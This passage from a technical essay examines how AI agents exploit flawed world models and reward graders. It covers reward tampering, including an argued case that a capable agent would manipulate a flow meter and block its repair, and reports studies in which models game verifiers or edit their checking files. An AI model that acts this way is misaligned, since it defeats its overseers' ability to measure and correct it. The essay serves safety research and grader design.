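The agent might instead choose from 100 such pumps, all with a real breakdown rate of 1%. The model has the correct rate for 99 of them and 0.5% for the other. Its average error is only 0.005 percentage points, and an agent that picked a pump at random would pick the misjudged one 1% of the time. But the best plan in the model is to run that pump at full speed, so a well-trained agent chooses it every time. The agent would have avoided the pump if the model had overestimated its breakdown rate, so optimisation selects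 the errors that make a plan look better than it is.

#### The exploitation theorem

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a general version of this, the counterpart for world models of Skalse and colleagues' result about rewards. Two world models are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, as they do with full and reduced speed here. The theorem assumes finitely many states, all reachable, and a finite number of actions, at least two. If the set of policies contains an open set, every pair of world models is exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

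The proof uses small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If some change raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies before and after the change form an exploiting pair. For the pump, using full speed slightly more often is such a change. If no policy has such a change, the two returns always rise and fall together, and the proof shows that the models rank all policies in the same order. A wrong model can therefore be safe, but only if its errors never change how policies are ranked.

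Restricting the agent to a finite list of plans helps less with world models than with rewards. The conditions that guarantee a useful unhackable proxy reward do not guarantee a useful unexploitable world model, and nobody has yet found necessary and sufficient conditions for one.

The theorem counts even tiny reversals, so the paper also measures their size. Two models are ε-exploitable if they disagree about a pair of policies and each puts the difference in return above ε. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the probability of any set of next states after a single action. No reversal of that size can occur if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

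H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. Reducing δ to 0.0001 raises H to 101, so making the model 100 times as accurate extends the safe horizon only about ninefold. The pump's horizon is 100 steps, and its δ of 0.005 is far too large for a guarantee at ε = 1 over that many steps. With γ = 0.9, the horizon falls to 10 steps and the reversal disappears. Full speed is then better both in the model (9.6 against 6) and in reality (9.2 against 6).

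Inside the safe horizon, the model's estimate of any policy's return is off by at most ε. A designer who picks the policy with the highest return in the model therefore gets a real return within 2ε of the best policy's. δ is hard to know because it is the largest error anywhere in the model, not the average error on past data.

#### Using a conservative model as a grader

The theorem does not refute guaranteed safe AI, because a safety guarantee needs a true limit, not a correct ranking. Suppose the engineers assume only that p lies between 0.5% and 2%, and the grader scores each plan by its worst case in that range. Full speed then scores 33.6 and reduced speed 60, so training favours reduced speed. If p were 0.5%, reduced speed would return 6.9 units less than full speed. If p were 3%, the worst case would not be a true limit, and the guarantee would fail.

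Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has less pressure to optimise further. A grader could do this by giving a reward of 1 to any plan whose worst case is at least 55, and no more for a higher one. An agent that already gets full reward at reduced speed then gains nothing by finding an error in the model. But if no honest plan reaches the threshold, exploiting an error may be the only way to get the reward.

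If the model is wrong with probability at most q at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this guaranteed probability is only 37% if q is one in a thousand, but 99.9% if q is one in a million. This q must hold for the policy that training produces. An estimate from ordinary operation will be too low if training leads the agent to situations where the model is least accurate.

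### Interfering with the device that delivers the reward

Designers can avoid predicting the water supply by measuring it with a flow meter on the town's main pipe, so the reward contains no prediction error. But the meter is also part of the world, so an agent that acts in the world may be able to affect it.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied a model in which every state has a true reward and an observed reward, which may differ. They proved that no agent can guarantee good results without some assumption about where the two differ, because very different true rewards can produce the same observations.

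*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of interference. An agent can give the reward function false inputs, for instance by pumping the same water around a loop past the meter. It can also change the reward function itself, such as by editing the program that converts readings into rewards.

They proposed a design principle against each. The first is to have the agent judge its future plans by its current reward function. The agent then has no reason to change that function, since a plan to change it would score no better under the current one. This does not stop the agent from looping the water. Against false inputs, they proposed computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the state of the world instead of from raw readings. An agent that correctly believes the water is going in circles then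 gets no reward for it.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argued that a sufficiently capable agent would look for such interference. Applied to the pump, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses. Its reward may depend on the water that reaches the town, or on the number that the meter sends.
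2. In normal operation both predict the same rewards, so more experience of the same kind cannot separate them.
3. The agent can test them by looping some water past the meter. If the reward rises, it depends on the number.
4. The best plan is then to control the number, and to stop anyone from repairing the meter.

The argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as a person, plans rationally to maximise future reward, has no strong built-in bias toward the hypothesis about the town, and can run the test without giving up much reward. A trained model may not plan this way. But if it loops the water by accident during training and the reward rises, the training algorithm will reinforce the behaviour even if the model never planned it.

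A channel claim for the pump would be that any two runs that deliver the same water to the town earn the same reward, whatever else the agent does. Proving this requires a model of every way the agent could affect the meter, including through the people who maintain it. Proving a claim about measurement therefore still requires a world model, but of a pipe and a meter instead of a whole town.

Designers can simplify that model by placing the meter beyond the reach of anything the agent controls and comparing its readings with an independent measurement, such as the level in the town's tank. Tegmark and Omohundro's tamper-detecting sensors would serve the same purpose. Human feedback is harder to protect, because the person who rates the agent's work is part of the reward mechanism and has to read what the agent writes. Dalrymple and colleagues, citing Cohen and colleagues, note that an agent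 might maximise such a reward by taking control of the mechanism instead of doing what people wish.

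## Estimating the risk that remains

Everything that connects a theorem to a running reward, such as a compiler, a proof checker or a flow meter, leaves some doubt about whether the guarantee holds. In ordinary software, engineers can often tolerate a flaw that appears once in a million uses. The same flaw is more serious in a reward, because training makes behavior that scored well more likely to happen again.

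### How a rare flaw spreads

Suppose a grader gives full reward to one kind of wrong submission, and the untrained model produces it once in a million rollouts. The chance that ten million rollouts include at least one is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000 ≈ 1 − e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 99.995%.

Training changes how often a bug is exploited, whereas a one-in-a-million bug in a text editor stays that rare. As a simple model, suppose each update multiplies the odds of a fully rewarded act against an unrewarded one by e, about 2.72. If honest success is negligible, the exploit's odds after k updates are 10⁻⁶ × eᵏ. The odds reach 1, meaning the exploit appears in half of all rollouts, when k = ln(10⁶) ≈ 13.8, or after about 14 updates.

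Honest successes grow by the same factor, so the ratio of exploits to honest successes stays constant however long training lasts. A flaw that is almost harmless on an easy task can therefore ruin training on a very hard one. If half of all rollouts succeed honestly at the start, there are two exploits per million honest successes. If only one rollout in ten million succeeds honestly, exploits are ten times as common as honest successes and make up 10/11, or about 91%, of rewarded runs.

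This arithmetic follows from a general result in *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026). An update of this kind raises the total probability of rewarded responses to a task but leaves the proportions among them unchanged. Real training differs from this model in several ways. A trainer can reinforce only what the agent has already produced, so the count of 14 updates excludes the wait for the first hit, which would average 1,000 updates at 1,000 rollouts per update. Ordinary gradient training also favours whichever of two equally rewarded responses is already more common, which helps honest work on the easy task and the exploit on the hard one.

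Another departure is that one network handles every task, so what it learns on one affects the others. Li and colleagues studied this with a small network and 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The grader accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem, and they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. At the start, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong.

When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, that share fell to 2.5%, because training on all the problems where the answer failed lowered its probability. When one wrong answer worked on all 64, the share averaged 16%, too close to the starting value to count as a change. At three times the learning rate, it rose by 60 percentage points. The number of problems sharing an answer made almost no difference when each problem had its own copy of the network.

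Flaws that work on many tasks therefore deserve repair first. A soundness bug in a proof checker is an extreme case, because it can affect every task. Li and colleagues compared two patches that removed equally many wrong acceptances. The network reached 98.7% accuracy after the patch that removed a shared wrong answer, and 90.9% after the patch that removed scattered ones. The gap was 38 percentage points at the higher learning rate. The network had only about 100,000 parameters, so the effect sizes may not carry over to language models.

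### Flaws that training exploited

Most experiments cannot measure the true reward of every rollout. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) uses a task where a program can compute it exactly. The model has to cite the features of a situation that explain why an access policy allowed or blocked an action. There are only ten features and 124,416 possible situations, so the program can list every minimal set of features that determines the decision. The true score falls if the model leaves out relevant features or cites irrelevant ones.

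A 4-billion-parameter model was trained for 150 steps against each of several flawed graders, while the exact grader also scored every rollout. The model's true score before this training was 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

| Grader used in training | Its flaw | True score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Stale policy | One rule of the policy is missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
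| Language-model judge | A model decides which features the text cites | 0.865 |
| Coarse categories | Some similar features count as the same | 0.844, 0.806 |
| 5% noise | Misreads each feature at random 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Recall only | No penalty for irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| 15% noise | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
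| Sufficiency | Checks only that the cited features are enough | 0.667, 0.639 |
| 30% noise | Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |

The sufficiency and recall-only graders scored explanations above their true value, and the model responded by citing nearly everything. In one sufficiency run, the grader's score on new cases was 0.940, while the true score had fallen to 0.667. The outcome-only grader failed because almost every rollout contained the right decision. In 137 of the 150 steps, all attempts scored the same, so the model learned nothing.

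Arunkumar and colleagues had also measured how often each grader ranks the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half, which requires no training. The rate was 50% for the outcome-only grader, 21% for sufficiency and 3% for one version of the coarse categories. For the same amount of misranking, optimistic graders did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones.

The sufficiency grader also did damage in all ten further runs with different software, and in seven of them the damage exceeded two standard errors. But the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and none of the explanations that Arunkumar and colleagues tested accounted for the difference. Their method is better at identifying a dangerous grader than at predicting how much harm it will do.

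*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in graders for logic puzzles. A model sees descriptions of trains, some labelled eastbound, and must find a rule such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The grader checks only that the rule gives the right labels, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. A stricter grader renames the trains and applies the rule again, so a list of names fails.

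Shortcuts were more common on harder puzzles, with 40 in the ten easiest levels and 458 in the ten hardest. GPT-5-mini produced 0, 32 and 84 shortcuts as its reasoning effort rose from low to high. The GPT-4 models and Ministral produced none, but they differ from GPT-5 in more than their training. Helff and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a controlled experiment in which they trained two copies of one model and changed only the grader. The gap between the two graders' scores kept widening for the copy trained with the weak grader and stayed near zero for the copy trained with the strict one.

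The damage from a false pass also depends on what the model does to obtain it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a grader that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. Final accuracy was 85.6% with a correct grader, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect graders. Models could begin with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic, but to use "python" they wrote text that looked like code and made up its output.

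The grader's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how well training went. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues had the grader accept answers close to the right one. When it accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse, apparently because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

Graders that use a language model can fail in the same way. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent in training learned to put increasingly complex code into its messages until the grader wrongly accepted them. Adding a check on message style stopped this.

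### Flaws that did little harm

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added random errors to the test results of a model learning to program. Each time a task came up, they reversed the results of the whole group of attempts together with probability p. At error rates up to 20%, the final score stayed within 1 point of the score from training without errors, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower. These figures are averages from a few runs each, and the confidence interval at 20% extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

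Random noise that reverses the grades of a whole group of attempts mostly cancels out. Each reversal flips every difference between the attempts in that group, so if a fraction p of groups is reversed, the average training signal is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p times the correct one. At p = 20%, the signal is 60% as strong but still points the right way. Errors in grading single attempts did more damage at the same rate. Plesner and colleagues note that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots, where a grader makes the same mistake every time.

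*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested persistent mistakes by training models on 250 programming tasks with either the original tests, about three per task, or a larger set of about 105 per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On new tasks, however, the models trained with the larger set did only 0.20 points better, and a gap above 0.75 was unlikely. Nearly half of the suspect programs that had earned rewards were actually wrong, but their share did not grow during training. The untrained models had already made the same mistakes, and nothing suggests that training taught the models to seek them out. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

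Graders that wrongly reject good work usually slow training, since a model can learn to avoid whatever triggers the rejection. Egashira and colleagues used a grader that rejected every correct answer written in English, and one model learned to answer in Chinese. Its arithmetic recovered, but a designer probably would not have wanted it to switch languages.

A model may not use a flaw even if it could exploit it deliberately. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of planted exploit. Models from the Qwen 3 family learned to use the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the instructions asked them to look for exploits. The researchers then fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt didn't ask for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than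 5%. The same flawed grader could therefore be much riskier with one model than with another.

Earlier training also affects whether a model learns to cheat. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models solved number puzzles and could also edit the file that checked their answers. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then added a step before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning models on about 15,600 sample solutions, of which 1.2% cheated. Two models that had not learned to cheat before did so in more than 96% of their final attempts, though Llama 3.1 8B still did not. The cheating solutions were in the data because the filter kept everything that passed the tests. As in the worked example, more frequent cheating at the start gave the algorithm more to reinforce.

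Taken together, these errors did little harm under the tested conditions:

- random errors at moderate rates, if the trainer draws them afresh each time
- errors that change the scores but rarely their order, as with the stale policy
- wrongful rejections that the model can learn to avoid
- false passes that the model produces by accident and does not learn to seek.

Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. As reasons for caution, they note that in one study a model collapsed when 30% of its rewards were reversed at random, and that 44 of the 46 training studies they reviewed used a Qwen model.

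The results on random noise give little reassurance about a gap in a proof, because an unsound proof checker or a wrongly compiled grader accepts the same bad submission every time.

### What the training log cannot reveal

The reward can rise while correct work becomes less common. If the pass rate rises from 50% to 60%, but the share of passes that are false rises from 10% to 30%, then the share of rollouts that pass with correct work falls from 45% to 42%.

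*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that no analysis of the training record alone can reliably reveal whether a grader is accepting wrong submissions. Suppose two worlds have the same grader, model and tasks, but every accepted submission is correct in the first and some are wrong in the second. Training uses only the grader's verdicts, so the logs follow the same probability distribution in both worlds. An alarm based on the logs that goes off 80% of the time in the second world must also go off 80% of the time in the first, where there are no errors to detect. For the same reason, no automatic correction based only on the logs can guarantee fewer false passes without risking the rejection of correct submissions.

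The theorem does not apply to someone who uses other information about correctness, for example by reading the submissions or running a stricter checker. Moya and colleagues call this an audit and show how a trainer can use audited examples to reduce false passes while increasing correct ones.

By the earlier arithmetic, about two rewarded runs in a million are exploits on the task with 50% honest success, so a random sample of 300 would almost certainly contain none. On the task with one honest success in ten million, a rewarded run has a 91% chance of being an exploit. Auditors should therefore check every rewarded run on tasks that the model has almost never solved, and a smaller random sample of the rest.

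### Adding up the doubts

Before training, the designers can estimate how likely the whole chain is to hold. Suppose they have six links: the specification, the model of the reward path, the compiled code, the proof checkers, the isolation and the hardware. If each is 99% likely to hold, the union bound limits the chance that at least one fails to the sum of the separate chances:

1% + 1% + 1% + 1% + 1% + 1% = 6%.

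The bound holds however the failures are related. The chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99⁶, about 5.9%, if they were independent, and 1% if they always happened together.

The weakest link contributes most to the sum. If the specification is 90% likely to be right and the other five links are each 99.9% likely to hold, the upper limit on the risk is 10.5%. Making the proof checkers ten times as reliable lowers it only to 10.41%. The designers would gain much more by having another person review the specification.

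These percentages are judgments of how likely the system is to have a flaw somewhere. A 6% chance of a flaw does not mean that 6% of rewards will be wrong. All the rewards may be right if there is no flaw, but training may reinforce a flaw until most of them are wrong.

It is hard to know how much a second proof checker reduces the risk, because the two checkers may share flaws. Suppose each has a 1% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both checkers are flawed is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. If a flaw in one always comes with a flaw in the other, the chance is 1% and the second checker adds nothing. In general, it is 1% times the chance that the second is flawed given that the first is. A cautious claim should use 1% unless evidence supports a lower figure, since one false proof has already passed two separately written Lean checkers.

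### A checker that may be perfect

Nuclear engineers have faced a similar problem. The Sizewell B power station in the UK has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. One depends on about 100,000 lines of software, and its designers had to show that it would fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The other is hard-wired and much simpler.

Multiplying the failure rates of two such systems can badly underestimate how often both fail, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each system independently fails on 10% of the hard demands and on no others. Each system then fails on one demand in 1,000, and multiplying gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. The actual joint rate is 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000.

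Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid this by asking a different question about the simple system. They call it "possibly perfect", meaning that it may have no fault that could ever cause a critical failure. Let p_A be the probability that the complex system A fails on a randomly selected demand, and p_B the probability that the simple system B is not perfect. Both systems can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect. As a worst case, assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Then

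P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether B has a fault does not depend on which demand arrives, however hard that demand is. If A fails on a random demand with probability p_A = 1/1,000 and B has a fault with probability p_B = 1/100, the probability that both fail on that demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

Uncertainty about the two numbers can reintroduce dependence. Suppose an engineer thinks the problem is equally likely to be easy, with p_A = 0.0001 and p_B = 0.001, or hard, with p_A = 0.0019 and p_B = 0.019. The averages are still 1/1,000 and 1/100, but the average of the products is about 1.8 in 100,000, almost twice the earlier figure. Littlewood and Rushby derive a more conservative bound for such cases.

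A designer might apply this to a reward that requires a submission to pass both a test suite and a verified checker. A bad submission is then a "demand", and a system fails if it accepts one.

#### Why training strains the assumptions

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains the assumptions with two urns. One contains every possible demand, and the other contains every program that the developers of B might have written. The draws from the two urns are independent. Successive demands must also be independent and come from the same distribution. This is reasonable for a reactor, where months may pass between demands.

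Training breaks these conditions. Each update makes submissions like the successful ones more likely, so the distribution changes and later submissions depend on earlier ones. The changes also depend on B, because only a faulty B lets a bad submission pass both systems, earn a reward and become more common.

The bound of one in 100,000 therefore applies, at best, to bad submissions made before training has adapted to the grader. After that, if B is faulty and the agent finds a submission that gets past both systems, almost every rollout may earn a false reward. The chance that training ends this way can be as high as p_B, or 1%. A low failure rate for A helps only if A rejects the submissions that get past B.

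A perfect checker accepts no bad submission, whatever the agent tries, so the probability that the checker is perfect is still a lower limit on the probability that it never fails. Zhao and colleagues point out that this limit holds however long the checker runs. A proof can directly raise the probability that the checker is perfect, if the theorem covers the right property.

Testing cannot easily do the same. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. A fuzzing campaign as long as lean-zip's would give a limit of about 3 in 100 million, but only for inputs like those the fuzzers made. Zhao and colleagues also report that, on the most cautious assumptions, even an endless run of successful tests may not increase confidence that the system is perfect, because a tiny failure rate would explain the results equally well.

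They therefore suggest claiming "quasi-perfection", a failure rate so small that a failure is unlikely in the system's lifetime. A reactor that faces 100 demands in 50 years needs a rate of about one in 10,000 for a 99% chance of no failure. A training run with 100 million bad submissions would need a rate of one in 10 billion for the same chance, and even this would not be enough if the agent learned to produce the rare submissions that cause failures.

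### A model claim

A useful claim shows what the developers have proved, what they have only assumed and what would change their minds. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the grader's version and settings, and its rates of false passes and false rejections on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. They also recommend adversarial tests of any grader that uses a language model. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes fuzzing the grader before training, so that developers can find some exploits before the agent does.

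The following claim is for an imaginary grader that rewards proofs written in Lean. The test results are invented.

> We have proved that, in our model of the grader, a submission earns 1 only if its theorem matches our reference statement, it uses no axioms beyond the three standard ones, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accept the proof. Every other submission earns 0, and the agent can affect the reward only through the file it submits. We have not proved that either checker is sound. The claim covers single files that use ordinary definitions, lemmas, standard tactics and our fixed library, but it does not cover how the agent found the proof. The grader gives 0 to files that add commands, change options, call foreign functions or rely on compiled code to prove a statement. We use Lean 4.34.0 and GMP 6.3.0, and the attached list gives the exact versions of the library, Comparator, nanoda,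 the compiler and the operating system, along with all container settings. We assume that: (1) our reference statements express the intended problems; (2) our model includes every way the agent could affect the score; (3) the compiled grader and the programs around it behave as the model requires; (4) no false proof passes both checkers; (5) the containers keep the agent's code away from the grader and the reward; and (6) the hardware works as documented. We judge each assumption to be at least 99% likely, so we put the chance that one or more is false at no more than 6%. If one is false, training may find the flaw and reinforce it. In tests, the grader rejected all 97 invalid proofs from Lean Kernel Arena and accepted 1,940 of 2,000 honest proofs, and attackers who had its source code earned no false reward in 5,000 attempts. During training, we inspect every first success on a task and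 recheck a random 300 other rewarded proofs each day, using a separate machine and a third checker. We withdraw the claim if anyone changes a listed version or setting, if someone reports a soundness bug in either checker or an escape from our containers, if the checkers disagree and we cannot explain why, or if an audit finds a false reward. We then stop training, recheck every rewarded proof and return to a model saved before the first false reward. We make the claim again only after we have repaired the fault and repeated the proof and the tests.

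A coding grader would need a different first paragraph. Its developers could claim that a submission earns a reward of 1 only if it passes every listed test, but they would have to add that a wrong program might pass every test too. They should also report how many deliberately wrong programs the tests rejected.
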